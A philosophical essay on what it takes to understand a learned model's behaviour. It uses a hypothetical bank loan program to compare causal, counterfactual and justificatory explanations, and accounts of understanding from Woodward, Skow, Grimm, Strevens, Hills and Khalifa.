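# What It Takes to Understand a Learned Model's Behaviour

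## The question, and the terms it needs

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain why machine-learned programs behave as they do. Its methods can often identify which inputs, internal parts or training examples affected what a program did. Whether a person who has that information understands the program's behaviour depends partly on what understanding is, a question philosophers have long written about.

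A bank might use a program of this kind to decide on loans. The program refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the refusal comes with a report that lists income and postcode as the two largest contributors. Designers have built similar reports. In a sample from *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021), an applicant called Mary reads that the percentage of her accounts that never fell into arrears should rise from 87 to 89, and that she should first improve the time since her last credit inquiry. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require lenders to give reasons for a refusal, as *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) notes.

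The applicant, or an engineer at the bank, might want to know any of four things, and the report answers at most one of them:

1. Which facts made the difference?
2. How did the program combine them?
3. Why does that combination give this answer?
4. Is the answer justified?

Someone can know which facts mattered to a decision without knowing how they combined. Suppose postcodes fall into two groups, A and B, and the applicant lives in B. One rule could give a point for every £1,000 of income, add 15 points for a postcode in group A, and approve at 45 points. Another could approve everyone in group A, and people in group B who earn at least £45,000. Both rules refuse this applicant, and under both, either a £45,000 income or a group A postcode would have secured the loan. But the points rule would refuse someone in group A who earns £20,000, because they score only 35 points, while the other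 rule would approve them.

Suppose the engineer learns that the bank's program follows the points rule. The engineer can now see how the program reached the refusal, but may still wonder why a postcode should be worth 15 points. Perhaps borrowers in group B defaulted more often in the past. Perhaps the bank had very few records from group B, and a handful of bad ones swung the result. Or the postcode may stand in for something else, such as house prices. A horizontal explanation gives the facts that affect an outcome, and a vertical explanation gives the reasons they have that effect.

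The applicant can accept all of this and still ask whether the bank should have refused. A postcode might predict default fairly well and still be something a lender shouldn't use. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, suggest that people who claim a right to an explanation mostly want the reasons that justify the decision, rather than a scientific account of how it came about. They add that giving those reasons will usually require some explanation of the decision too, so the two requests are hard to separate in practice.

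### What a learned model is

If a person had written the points rule, nobody would need research to discover it. But the bank's program is a learned model, which means its behaviour comes from numbers, called parameters, that were set by training on examples rather than chosen by anyone.

Training works by repeated correction. Engineers collect records of past borrowers, each with an income, an age, an address and a note of whether the borrower repaid. The program starts with more or less arbitrary parameters and predicts an outcome for each record. A separate learning algorithm measures the error in the predictions and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. After many rounds, the predictions fit the records well, and the bank uses the program to assess new applicants. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, uses a similar loan risk assessor to illustrate that developers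 choose the general type of program, the learning algorithm and the data. They do not typically choose the final parameter values, so they do not wholly determine how the program solves the problem.

Many learned models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters known as weights, adds up the products, applies a non-linear function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. An engineer with access to the network can print out every weight, but Beisbart and Räz observe that so many units interact that researchers cannot easily match their activity to anything people recognise in the data. Zednik makes the stronger point that networks often represent abstract properties of their data in ways that do not correspond to individual parameters, so someone who knows all the parameters may still not know what explains the behaviour.

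The right knowledge also varies from person to person. Zednik borrows the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all the elements relevant to explaining it. A bank teller can operate the loan program knowing only what its entries and output mean, but the engineer who has to repair it needs to know about the variables in between.

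Interpretability researchers respond to this opacity in two broad ways. Some study only how the model's outputs vary with its inputs, which is the approach behind the loan report. Others study the model's internal workings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as the search for the mechanisms by which a model works, meaning its organised parts and what they do to produce the behaviour. The paper places this work among efforts to build explanations for theorists rather than for lay people such as loan applicants. Medicine has a similar division, since a randomised trial can establish that a drug brings about recovery without revealing the mechanism by which it does so.

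### Causes as answers to "what if?"

Both approaches look for causes, so we need a definition of a cause. A falling barometer often precedes a storm, but moving the needle can't start one, because a drop in air pressure causes both. We can capture this difference by treating causes as things one could in principle use to change their effects. The philosopher James Woodward gave this idea an influential modern form in 2003. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* presents it, C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of E's values.

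An "intervention" here is a change to C that can affect E only through C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* shows why this condition is needed with the example of a drug that has no effect of its own. If patients recover because receiving a pill encourages them, their recovery results from the doctor giving them the drug, but not from the drug's chemistry. Giving the drug therefore doesn't count as an intervention on the drug. An intervention also doesn't have to be something a human could carry out. For example, the moon's gravity causes the tides, although nobody can adjust it.

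A causal factor in a particular outcome is anything that would have changed the outcome if it had been different while other things stayed fixed. Learned models suit this test unusually well because an engineer can change an applicant's income from £30,000 to £45,000, leave every other entry alone and run the program again, whereas nobody can rerun last year's economy with a different interest rate. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that people should receive the result of such a test, for example that the bank refused them a loan at an income of £30,000 but would have lent to them at £45,000. The result was meant to help the applicant understand the decision, contest it, or get a different one next time.

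The test shows what the program's output depends on, which may have little to do with how the world works. Wachter and colleagues compare the program to a person who trusts somebody for being a Capricorn, even though the star sign makes nobody trustworthy. Similarly, the program's sensitivity to income does not establish that a higher income makes people repay. The result also depends on which other entries are kept fixed. A rise from £30,000 to £45,000 often comes with a new job, which may alter other entries on the form, so Wachter and colleagues suggest working out changes of income together with changes of career where that gives a more realistic picture. If a low income and a recent default would each have been enough for refusal, changing either one alone leaves the outcome as it was, and a test that varies one entry at a time will find no causal factor.

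For Woodward, explaining an outcome takes more than naming a factor that passes the test. The explanation must include a true causal generalisation, E = f(C), that links the outcome to its causes, and the actual values of those causes, from which the outcome follows. The generalisation must also yield what the outcome would have been had those values been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the electric field around a long straight wire. The field's strength at distance r is λ/(2πε₀r), where λ is the charge per unit length and ε₀ is a constant. This formula follows from Coulomb's law, the shape of the wire and the distribution of charge along it. Coulomb's law also yields the field that would result if someone bent the wire into a loop. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation, because repainting the wire would not change the field.

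Some explanations of this kind hold over a wider range of changes than others. Hooke's law relates the force in a spring to its extension, but it fails once the spring stretches too far. The sentence about £45,000 has a very narrow range because it covers only one what-if question about one applicant. The points rule covers every what-if question about income and postcode, including whether an income of £30,000 would be enough in group A, which it would.

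### Explanations on paper and understanding in people

By that standard, the bank may already have an explanation of every refusal it has issued. The model's parameters determine its output for the applicant's entries and what the output would have been for any others. But nobody given those parameters would feel that they understood the refusal much better.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, accept the conclusion this suggests. Working from four older accounts of scientific explanation, they consider a network that classifies breast scans. Its classification of a particular scan can be deduced from a list of every weight and connection, together with the numbers that encode the scan. They argue that this deduction is an explanation, and that extra complexity can make it much harder to understand but cannot stop it from being an explanation. Their argument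 depends on separating explanation from understanding, which people often confuse. An explanation is content that a person can write down and that is correct or incorrect whoever reads it, while understanding is a state of a person. The engineer who built the network may therefore understand an explanation that a radiologist or the patient does not.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez denies that the list of weights is a scientific explanation. One reason is that the best known of the four accounts requires a law of nature among the premises, whereas a list of weights only states particular facts about one artefact. Páez also argues that nobody can verify which parameters produced an output, because many different settings would predict equally well. This argument seems weak, because the bank's engineers can read the parameters from the file and don't need to infer them from the data. Páez's better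 argument is that in a non-linear network the effect of changing one input depends on the values of all the others, so even a complete view of the weights does not reveal how income bears on the decision. The two sides therefore agree that a person could have the list and not understand the refusal, whether or not the list counts as an explanation. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still lists what qualifies as an explanation among the field's unresolved questions.

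Understanding is also different from feeling that one understands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), psychologists have found that people often believe they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken. A tidy loan report could easily give its readers the same false confidence.

An explanation can address a single output or a general pattern. The applicant asks about one refusal, while a regulator might ask why the bank turns down so many people in group B. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) observes that most work on explainable systems has concentrated on particular cases, and mainly on the input features behind them. Answering one kind of question does not automatically answer the other. The two invented rules give the same result for the applicant on £30,000 but different results for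 some other people, so the regulator cannot tell from an explanation of that one refusal which rule is in force. Conversely, living in group B makes refusal more likely in general under the points rule, but an applicant from group B who earns £20,000 would have been refused with either postcode, so the postcode by itself made no difference for that person.

### The dispute

According to a view that goes back at least to Aristotle, understanding why something happened means knowing its cause. Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* approvingly quotes the philosopher Peter Lipton, who wrote that going from knowing that something is so to understanding why takes "simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes". Someone who holds this view can still find the loan report inadequate, because it gives two causes and omits many others, including how the two interact, the steps inside the model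 and the past defaults that shaped its parameters. They would improve the report by adding more of these causes.

Critics reply that a person can know the cause and still not understand. In an example from Duncan Pritchard, a child whose house has burned down learns from the fire chief that faulty wiring caused the fire. The child now knows the cause but has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Alison Hills similarly argues that someone who has accepted the reason for a conclusion on trust may not know what to conclude in a similar case. Both think that understanding requires something more, perhaps a sense of how the cause brings about the effect, or an ability to handle related questions. Grimm answers that these critics set too low a standard for knowing a cause. If knowing a cause includes seeing how changes in it would or would not change the effect, then the child does not yet know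 the cause in the relevant sense, and the example does not refute the traditional view. Other defenders, including Kareem Khalifa, grant that understanding involves abilities but deny that these are special, since ordinary scientific knowledge involves them too.

The loan case does not obviously favour either side. Much of what the report lacks looks like further causal information. If the engineer wants to know why a postcode is worth 15 points, a defender of the causal view can answer that the old repayment records caused the parameter to take that value. This reply is less convincing when the applicant asks whether the refusal was justified, because the records could fully explain why the program uses postcodes without showing whether a bank should use them.

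## Which facts matter, and why those facts matter

Philosophers of psychology distinguish horizontal from vertical explanation, and philosophers of science have made a similar distinction between the reasons for an event and the reasons why those count as reasons. They disagree about which side a general rule, such as the bank's points rule, belongs on.

### Horizontal and vertical explanation

Bermúdez (2005), in *Philosophy of Psychology*, defines a horizontal explanation as one that explains a particular event or state by citing other events or states, usually earlier ones. If someone asks why a window broke, we might answer that a baseball hit it, and add that windows tend to break when baseballs hit them fast enough. The person could accept all this and still ask why that generalisation holds. To answer, we would describe the physical structure of glass. Bermúdez calls this a vertical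 explanation because it gives the grounds of the horizontal one, typically at a lower level of description. A few basic laws may have no vertical explanation.

Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, gives much the same account and traces the names to philosophers' diagrams, in which time runs from left to right and parts sit below the things they make up. Drayson defines vertical explanation a little more narrowly, as explaining a thing's features by its parts. For example, the molecular structure of glass explains how it shatters.

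This leaves out one natural explanation for a window's fragility, that the factory cooled the glass too quickly. The cooling happened years before the ball arrived, so it explains the fragility as an earlier event explains a later state. Similarly, to find out why a postcode carries 15 points, the engineer at the bank could study the units that compute the score or the training that set their weights. Either study could explain the postcode's effect, so both kinds of explanation are vertical in a broad sense, although only the first is about the model's parts.

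Other philosophers use "vertical" and "horizontal" differently. In *Grounding, reduction, and analysis*, Bader discusses properties that things have in virtue of more basic properties, as a barn is red in virtue of being crimson. Bader's vertical relation connects a property to the more basic ones. The horizontal relation is an identity between two properties at the same level that have exactly the same basis. Neither relation connects an event to earlier events.

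Bermúdez includes the generalisation about windows and baseballs in the horizontal explanation. By that standard, a loan report that lists income and postcode is an incomplete horizontal explanation, because it omits the rule that links them to the refusal. But one could also say the rule explains why income and postcode matter, which would make it part of the vertical explanation.

### Reasons, and why they are reasons

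Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, takes the second option and argues that the reasons why an event happened are its causes. For example, a bomb went off because someone lit the fuse, and lighting the fuse caused the explosion. Skow makes one exception, for facts that make up an event instead of causing it. Pincock (2017), in a review of Skow's book *Reasons Why*, gives the book's example of a room whose temperature changes because the average kinetic energy in it changes. The two changes are the same event, so the change in energy doesn't cause the change in temperature.

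Skow then separates the question of why an event happened from the question of why some fact is a reason why it happened. Facts that answer the first question are first-level reasons, and facts that answer the second are second-level reasons. This distinction is similar to the one between horizontal and vertical, though Skow doesn't use those words and the two distinctions don't coincide. In both, someone who already has an explanation asks why the facts in it bear on the outcome.

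Suppose someone strikes a match and it lights. The striking is a first-level reason why the match lit. The striking is a reason partly because there was oxygen in the room, so the oxygen is a second-level reason. The oxygen is also a first-level reason, since it helped cause the flame.

In another of Skow's examples, a fact explains why something is a reason without being a reason itself. Jill throws a rock at a window, Joan catches the rock in her mitt, and the window stays intact. Joan's catch is a reason why the window stayed intact. It is a reason because Jill threw the rock, since the window would otherwise have been in no danger. But nobody would say that the window stayed intact because Jill threw a rock at it. The what-if test for causal factors gives the same result, since the window would have broken without Joan's catch but would still have been intact without Jill's throw.

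In Skow's third example, someone drops a rock from 1 metre and it lands at 4.4 metres a second. For short falls with little air resistance, the impact speed s depends on the height d by the law s = √(2gd), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. With d = 1, this gives √19.6, or about 4.4. The first-level reason for the speed is that the person dropped the rock from 1 metre. The law is the reason why that height is a reason for that speed. Skow denies that the law is also a reason why the rock landed at 4.4 metres a second.

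An engineer can change the bank's points rule, unlike the law of falling bodies. Our applicant from group B scores 30 points but needs 45. If the engineer lowered the threshold to 30, the applicant would get the loan. The threshold is therefore one of the causes of the refusal, like oxygen in the match example, and also a reason why an income of £30,000 counts as too low.

The 15-point bonus for group A is more like Jill's throw. The applicant's postcode is a reason for the refusal, since a group A postcode would have raised the score to exactly 45, but it is a reason only because of the bonus. If the engineer changed the bonus to zero or 50, this applicant would still score 30 and be refused, because people in group B never receive the bonus. So an engineer who looked for the causes of this refusal by changing the model's parameters one at a time would miss the bonus, even though it explains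 why the postcode mattered.

The result would be different if the bank had stored the rule in another form. Suppose the program deducts 15 points from people in group B and approves anyone who scores at least 30. Every applicant gets the same decision as before, but the applicant now scores 15, and setting the deduction to zero would raise the score to 30 and secure the loan. Whether the number 15 is a cause of the refusal therefore depends on which version the bank uses, even though postcodes matter equally in both.

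### Why Skow excludes laws

Many accounts of explanation, including Woodward's and Carl Hempel's, the best known of the older ones, give laws or generalisations a more central place. Skow thinks that Hempel mistook second-level reasons for first-level ones. On a common view of causation, some law always connects a cause and its effect. If so, the law is a reason why the drop caused the impact speed, and hence a reason why the drop explains it. The example of Jill's throw shows that a second-level reason like this need not be a reason why the event itself happened.

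This argument shows only that laws could be second-level reasons without being first-level ones. Skow admits having no direct argument that laws are never both, and asks why anyone should think they are. Skow can account for our feeling that laws explain something by saying that they explain why causes explain their effects.

People who explain the rock's speed often mention the formula, and nobody objects, which seems to support the other side. Skow replies that a good response to a question may contain more than the answer. If Sally asks whether Caleb is coming to the party, "he's sick" is a good response, even though the only possible answers are yes and no. The speaker expects Sally to ask why Caleb isn't coming and answers that question in advance. Similarly, someone who mentions the formula answers the question about the speed by giving the height, then explains why the height matters.

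Skow treats mathematical truths like laws. In the city of Königsberg, nobody could take a walk that crossed every bridge exactly once. A walker who passes through a piece of land arrives by one bridge and leaves by another, so bridges are used in pairs everywhere except at the start and end of the walk. Such a walk is therefore possible only if every piece of land, or every piece but two, has an even number of bridges. Königsberg did not meet this condition. For Skow, the arrangement of the bridges caused each walker's failure, and the theorem explains why the arrangement was a reason for that failure.

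The philosopher Marc Lange thinks this explanation is not really causal, because the arrangement guarantees failure by mathematical necessity rather than by an ordinary law of nature. Skow insists that the arrangement is still a reason because it is a cause. The example matters for learned models because a mathematical fact can sometimes explain why a network's internal steps give the right answer, as it does for a small network trained to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock.

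### Whether the rule belongs in the answer

Lawler (2019), in *Levels of Reasons Why and Answers to Why Questions*, accepts for the sake of argument that laws are only second-level reasons, but says they can still be part of the answer to a why question. Hempel could have thought that a complete answer must mention a law without thinking that the law is itself a reason for the event, in which case he did not confuse the two levels.

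Lawler finds two arguments for the exclusion in Skow's work and rejects both. The first is that the law answers a follow-up question. But part of an answer can also answer another question. If a driver says that the car is next to Juliana's house, the only building in the street with a blue roof, the detail about the roof helps us recognise the house and is still part of the answer to where the car is. The second argument is that the formula alone doesn't explain why the rock landed at 4.4 metres a second. Lawler points out that parts of an answer often fail to answer the question alone. Someone might explain how they rescued a drowning woman by saying that they jumped in, swam five metres, grabbed her and brought her ashore. Swimming five metres is part of that explanation, though it doesn't explain the rescue by itself.

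Lawler's positive argument uses the example of a mother who has 23 strawberries and fails to divide them equally among three children. On Skow's view, the complete answer to why she failed is that she has 23 strawberries and three children. That answer would not satisfy someone who didn't realise that 23 is not divisible by three. If an answer has to be complete for a particular person, the answer for someone like this should include that fact. Lawler suggests that if completeness does not vary between people, a complete answer should include whatever the event depends on, which here means the arithmetic as well as the numbers of strawberries and children.

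The argument about particular people seems weaker, because Skow can say that satisfying a listener is what makes a response good. The argument about dependence is harder to answer, although Skow could deny that asking why an event happened means asking for everything it depends on. Lawler also identifies a weakness in the comparison with the party. Once Sally hears that Caleb isn't coming, her question is answered and his illness adds nothing, whereas the formula adds to the explanation of the rock's speed by connecting the height to the speed.

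Pincock defends Woodward on different grounds. Skow argues in his book that Woodward's theory rests on the same confusion as Hempel's. Pincock replies that Woodward holds another view of causes. If a general relation between heights and speeds is part of what it is for the drop to cause the speed, it is reasonable to include that relation among the reasons for the speed.

Suppose an applicant receives a list of every cause of the bank's refusal. For Skow, the list completely answers why the bank refused. Why those causes matter is a separate question, which the applicant may still be unable to answer. For Lawler, the list may not answer even the first question if it leaves out how the causes bear on the decision. On both views, a person could have the whole list and still be missing something important. The report in our example is incomplete on either view because it omits one of the causes,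 the threshold.

### Outcomes with many possible histories

Some of the most admired explanations in science include very little about particular causes. For example, the biologist Ronald Fisher explained why there is roughly one adult man for every adult woman. Every child has one father and one mother, so the males in a population have exactly as many children in total as the females. Suppose that 60 males and 40 females have 120 children. The males average two children each and the females three. Parents who tend to produce daughters can therefore expect more grandchildren, and if their offspring inherit the tendency, it will spread. The proportion of females rises until the numbers are equal and daughters no longer bring an advantage. When females are more common, sons bring the advantage and the ratio moves the other way.

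As Skow recounts, the philosopher Elliott Sober called this an equilibrium explanation and argued that it isn't causal. A causal explanation would describe an earlier state of the population and the forces that moved it to its present state. Fisher's argument instead shows that the ratio would have ended up near one to one under many possible histories. We can't learn from it what the ratio was in the year 1000 or how it changed afterwards.

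Skow replies that today's sex ratio does have a cause, but a less specific one than Sober had in mind. The exact ratio in the year 1000 is too detailed to be the cause, since many other ratios would have led to the same result. The cause is that the population was never all male or all female. This fact is the first-level reason, and Fisher's argument explains why it is a reason. Skow adds that nobody could learn that this fact is the reason without also learning why. A good response to the question therefore has to include Fisher's argument, even though the argument is not strictly part of the answer.

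This reply protects the claim that the reasons for events are causes, but it also shows how little we can learn from a cause. Learning that past populations contained both sexes would not help us understand why the numbers are equal. Nor would a complete record of the ratio in every generation, unless the reader also worked out that other starting ratios would have led to the same result. Someone who equates understanding with knowing causes can answer, as Grimm does, that properly knowing a cause includes knowing what would have happened if it had been different. But then Fisher's argument becomes part of knowing the cause, and a list of causes is no longer enough.

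### Explaining a model by its training

Engineers can explain a trained network in both of these ways. They could record every parameter after every training step, which would be like recording the sex ratio in every generation. Or they could try to show that training on certain data tends to produce a certain kind of model from many different starting points.

Training typically follows a rule of the form θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ(t) is the model's parameters after t steps and L, the loss, measures the model's errors on its training data. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the rule moves the parameters the opposite way, and η controls the size of the step. Suppose that, in a simplified version of the bank's program, training adjusts only the bonus for group A, w, and the repayment records give a loss of (w − 15)². The gradient is 2(w − 15).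 If η is 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the distance between w and 15. After 20 steps, a bonus that starts at 0 reaches about 14.8, and one that starts at 40 reaches about 15.3.

The engineer can therefore explain the final value from the records, without knowing where training began, because the records determine where the loss is lowest. Different records would have given the program a different bonus.

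*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) argues that researchers are beginning to develop a theory of this kind for real neural networks, and proposes calling it learning mechanics. In physics, many systems settle into an equilibrium at a local minimum of potential energy, where any small change would raise that energy. The paper compares this to a network whose parameters settle at a local minimum of the loss, which depends on the network's design and its training data. It also notes that researchers have unusually good access to this process, because they know the rule by which the parameters change and can measure every parameter at any point in training.

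Simon and colleagues draw some of their evidence from simplified networks whose training mathematicians can describe exactly, and from simple laws that relate a network's performance to its size and the amount of training. They also point to features that many different networks share, including similar internal representations. These shared features are the closest parallel to the sex ratio. If networks with different designs and different random starting parameters come to represent their data in similar ways, the details of any single training run are unlikely to explain why.

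The comparison with Fisher has limits. The simplified loss has only one lowest point, but the loss of a real network usually has many local minima, and two training runs may settle in different ones. Researchers might then be able to predict how accurate the network will be but not how it will work inside. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to deal mainly in broad statistics and average behaviour. They compare it to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. With a theory of that kind, the bank could predict how much its errors would fall with twice as many records, but the engineer could still not explain why postcodes are worth 15 points. The theory is also at an early stage. Simon and colleagues describe current understanding as primitive and say that engineers still find their training methods largely by trial and error.

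Another difference is that natural selection continues to act on the sex ratio, whereas the bank's program stops changing when training ends. If a disease killed many more men than women, selection would begin to favour sons. If the engineer set the postcode bonus to zero in the finished program, nothing would bring it back to 15. Training explains how the program acquired its rule, but the engineer has to look inside the program to see how it applies the rule to an applicant. The engineer could know that the old records favoured group A without knowing which units compute the bonus, or could find those units without knowing anything about the records.

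### Producing an outcome and justifying it

When the applicant asks why a postcode matters, they may want to know why anyone should count it against them, rather than anything about units or records. The question can be mechanistic, about why certain facts produce the outcome, or justificatory, about why those facts make the outcome correct or right.

Answers to the justificatory question can also have two levels. In *Varieties of Normative Explanation*, Fogal imagines that Billy kicks a cat for fun. What Billy did was wrong because he kicked a cat for fun, and because kicking cats for fun is wrong. The explanation combines a particular fact with a general principle, just as the explanation of the rock's speed combined a height with a formula. Fogal suggests that the principle holds because kicking cats for fun harms sentient creatures, which is itself wrong. Here too, philosophers dispute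 whether the principle is part of the explanation or only supports it. The principle explains why the kick was wrong but didn't help cause it, since Billy could have kicked the cat in exactly the same way if he had never heard of the principle.

A fact can also influence a decision without counting in its favour. In well-known experiments, people tended to avoid risks when the experimenters described the possible outcomes as gains, and to take risks when they described them as losses. *Self, inner speech, rationality and explanation* (Bermúdez, 2026) compares this effect to priming, in which something triggers a response without entering into a person's thinking about what they should do. Even if psychologists discovered exactly how the wording affects the choice, the wording would still not be a good reason for choosing either way.

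Everyday explanations of what people do often answer both questions at once. *How general are Marr's levels of analysis?* (Jurjako, 2025) gives the example of someone who transfers money because they want to settle a debt and believe the transfer will settle it. The belief and the desire explain why the transfer happened, and they also show why it was sensible. Bermúdez describes a long-running disagreement about whether explanations of the brain could provide grounds for explanations like this. Some philosophers say they could not, because nothing in the workings of the brain corresponds to standards of rationality. On their view, the brain's workings make it possible for people to act for reasons, but they do not make an explanation by reasons a good one. Others treat beliefs and desires as ordinary causes, which ordinary mechanisms could explain.

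With the bank's program, the old records can explain the 15 points without justifying them. The refusal might instead be justified by something the program did not use, such as the applicant having lost their job the day before. Väyrynen's *Grounding and Normative Explanation* describes as familiar the idea that facts about right and wrong can never be fully explained without reference to right and wrong. If that is correct, a complete account of the program and its training would not be enough to justify the refusal. The bank would also need to show that the postcode has normative relevance, meaning that it should count for or against a loan, which would require a principle about when a lender may hold other people's defaults against an applicant.

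## What understanding requires of a person

Suppose a clerk at the bank memorises every causal factor in our applicant's refusal: the income of £30,000, the postcode in group B, the threshold of 45 points and the rate of one point per £1,000. A colleague then asks whether the program would lend to someone in group A who earns £25,000, and the clerk does not know.

Part of the problem is that the list leaves out the 15-point bonus for group A, since a different bonus would not have changed this refusal. Without knowing the bonus, nobody could work out that the person in group A scores only 40 points. But even if the clerk memorised the whole points rule, including the bonus, they might be able to recite it but not apply it to anyone.

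*Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* (Khalifa, Islam and colleagues, 2022) reports that virtually all philosophers agree that someone can have an accurate explanation without understanding it, for example by memorising it by rote. Most also agree that such a person lacks some ability to reason. Philosophers disagree about whether the missing ability is to think up possible explanations, to test them against each other, or to say what would have happened if the facts had been different. They also disagree about whether more knowledge would supply everything the person lacks.

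### Grasping an explanation

Strevens (2013) argues in *No Understanding without Explanation* that understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation of it. The clerk has a correct explanation, so on this view they must have failed to grasp it, though it is hard to say what grasping is.

Understanding seems to take more than knowledge. Newton's laws explain Kepler's laws, which describe how the planets move. Strevens imagines someone who knows Newton's laws and has heard from a reliable source that Kepler's laws follow from them. This person knows every part of the explanation and knows that the parts fit together, but cannot see how the derivation goes. Strevens concludes that the person doesn't understand Kepler's laws, because they haven't grasped the explanation. He does not define grasping, and suggests that its nature may be the deepest question in philosophy.

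*Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (Strevens, 2024) attempts an answer, using a case much like the clerk's. Biologists often use models that assume animals mate at random. When this assumption is badly wrong, they may keep it and make the model's predictions more accurate by replacing the real number of animals with a smaller one, called the effective population. A standard formula for the effective population of a herd with M breeding males and F breeding females is 4MF/(M + F). A herd of 10 males and 90 females therefore loses genetic variants by chance about as fast as an ideal population of 36.

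Strevens imagines a student who has memorised several such formulas and the conditions for using each. The student answers straightforward exam questions correctly, but has no idea why anyone would put 36 into a model of 100 animals. Strevens thinks the student understands the loss of variants only to a limited degree. Learning the definition of effective population might not help, since the student could memorise that too. Nor do people always need a definition, since a dog owner can understand why dogs have a good sense of smell without any theory of what makes an animal a dog.

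Strevens proposes that people grasp a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. By this test, a clerk who grasped the points rule could pick out from a pile of refusals those in which the postcode made the difference. But the proposal mainly concerns simple properties. Strevens only suggests how it might extend to the way an explanation fits together, which is what the person who has heard about Kepler's laws fails to see.

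### Being able to use it

Alison Hills gives a more detailed test. As Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, reports, Hills thinks that people who understand why something is so must correctly believe the explanation and also have six abilities. Applied to the refusal, they must be able to:

1. follow someone else's explanation of it;
2. explain it in their own words;
3. infer the refusal from the reasons for it;
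4. infer what would happen in a similar case with slightly different facts;
5. give the right reasons when told about the refusal;
6. give the right reasons when told about a slightly different outcome.

The clerk can give the reasons for the refusal, because that takes only recitation. They may even be able to infer the refusal from its reasons, having memorised the two together. But they can't say what the program would do with the person in group A who earns £25,000, or explain why it approved someone in group B who earns £50,000 if they hear that it did.

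Hills's test may be too easy to pass, since the biology student can handle new cases as long as they are straightforward. Similarly, the bank could give the clerk a calculator and tell them to enter the income in thousands, add 15 for group A and check whether the total reaches 45. The clerk would then get the right result for every new applicant, and could even point to the numbers that produced it, without any sense of how the rule treats people.

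The philosopher of science Henk de Regt sets a requirement that this clerk would probably fail. As Beisbart explains it, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation that fits the data, does not contradict itself and rests on a theory they find intelligible. A theory is intelligible to people who can see its consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can tell that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Someone with a similar feel for the points rule would see immediately that a larger bonus could not help anyone in group B, while the clerk would have to try some examples on the calculator. A rule with thousands of interacting inputs might not be intelligible to anyone.

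### Knowing the cause

Grimm agrees that the clerk lacks something, but thinks it is knowledge of the causes. In one of Grimm's examples, a father knows that his son has just eaten peanuts and that the boy has hives and is struggling to breathe, but does not connect the two. We could try to fix this by telling him that the peanuts caused the reaction, but the fire chief told Pritchard's child the cause of the fire, and that did not seem to be enough.

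Grimm compares the child to someone who learns from a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293. A teacher might add that no other answer is possible. The person would then know this, but only because the teacher had said so, not because they saw it for themselves. Similarly, Grimm's standard for knowing a cause excludes a child who accepts the fire chief's word without further thought, but not one who sees that sound wiring would have saved the house.

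This standard is fairly easy to meet. Grimm claims to understand, without knowing the chemistry, why chopping onions makes people's eyes water. A chemist understands it better, and can predict that another vegetable with the same sulphur compounds would have the same effect. Likewise, the fire chief understands the fire better than the child does, but the child may understand it a little. Grimm worries that if understanding required the chemistry, it might also require the underlying physics, and then people would understand hardly anything.

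So a clerk who can only recite does not know the causes in Grimm's sense. A clerk has some understanding of the refusal if they see that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. Grimm also wonders whether anyone could really believe a causal claim without seeing that changing the cause would affect the outcome. A child who did not see this might just be repeating the fire chief's words.

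Grimm has arguably conceded a good deal to the critics. He accepts that seeing what effects a change would have is an ability, and Strevens places his theory among those that explain grasping by abilities. The traditional view survives because "knowing the cause" now includes much of what Pritchard and Hills said it left out.

Kareem Khalifa's theory ties understanding more closely to ordinary scientific knowledge. Khalifa and colleagues state it as three principles. First, to understand why something happened, a person must have a correct explanation of it. Second, they understand it better as they acquire more correct explanatory information, including how different explanations are related. Third, they understand it better as their grasp of this information comes to resemble scientific knowledge. This requires them to consider plausible alternatives, compare them using the best available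 evidence, and commit to the one that evidence best supports.

The clerk meets the minimum requirement, a correct explanation, but has never considered an alternative. An engineer might have tested whether the program approves everyone in group A by trying an applicant from that group who earns £20,000, and seen the program refuse. Khalifa would say the engineer understands the refusal better, even if both can state the same rule. The engineer would understand it better still if they knew how its causes were connected, such as whether postcodes affected the decision only through an estimate of house prices.

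### Whether more knowledge would be enough

Defenders of the traditional view can also argue that each ability the clerk lacks corresponds to something the clerk doesn't know. A clerk who can't say what happens to the person in group A may not know about the bonus. One who can't see that a larger bonus would leave group B unaffected may not have realised that only group A receives it. The biology student doesn't know that non-random mating speeds up the loss of variants, or that a smaller population number compensates for this. The child doesn't know that a damaged wire can overheat and set fire to things next to it. On this view, if they learned these facts, they could work out the answers by ordinary reasoning.

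These facts can include dependencies that are not causal. Xanthippe became a widow because her husband Socrates died, but his death did not cause her widowhood in the way a spark causes a fire. Grimm counts any relation of dependence as part of what a person can know, and treats the choice between "causes" and "dependencies" as terminological. A defender of the view could therefore include Skow's laws and Lawler's arithmetic among the things to be known. That makes the view much more plausible, but as with Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio, it requires more than a list of causes.

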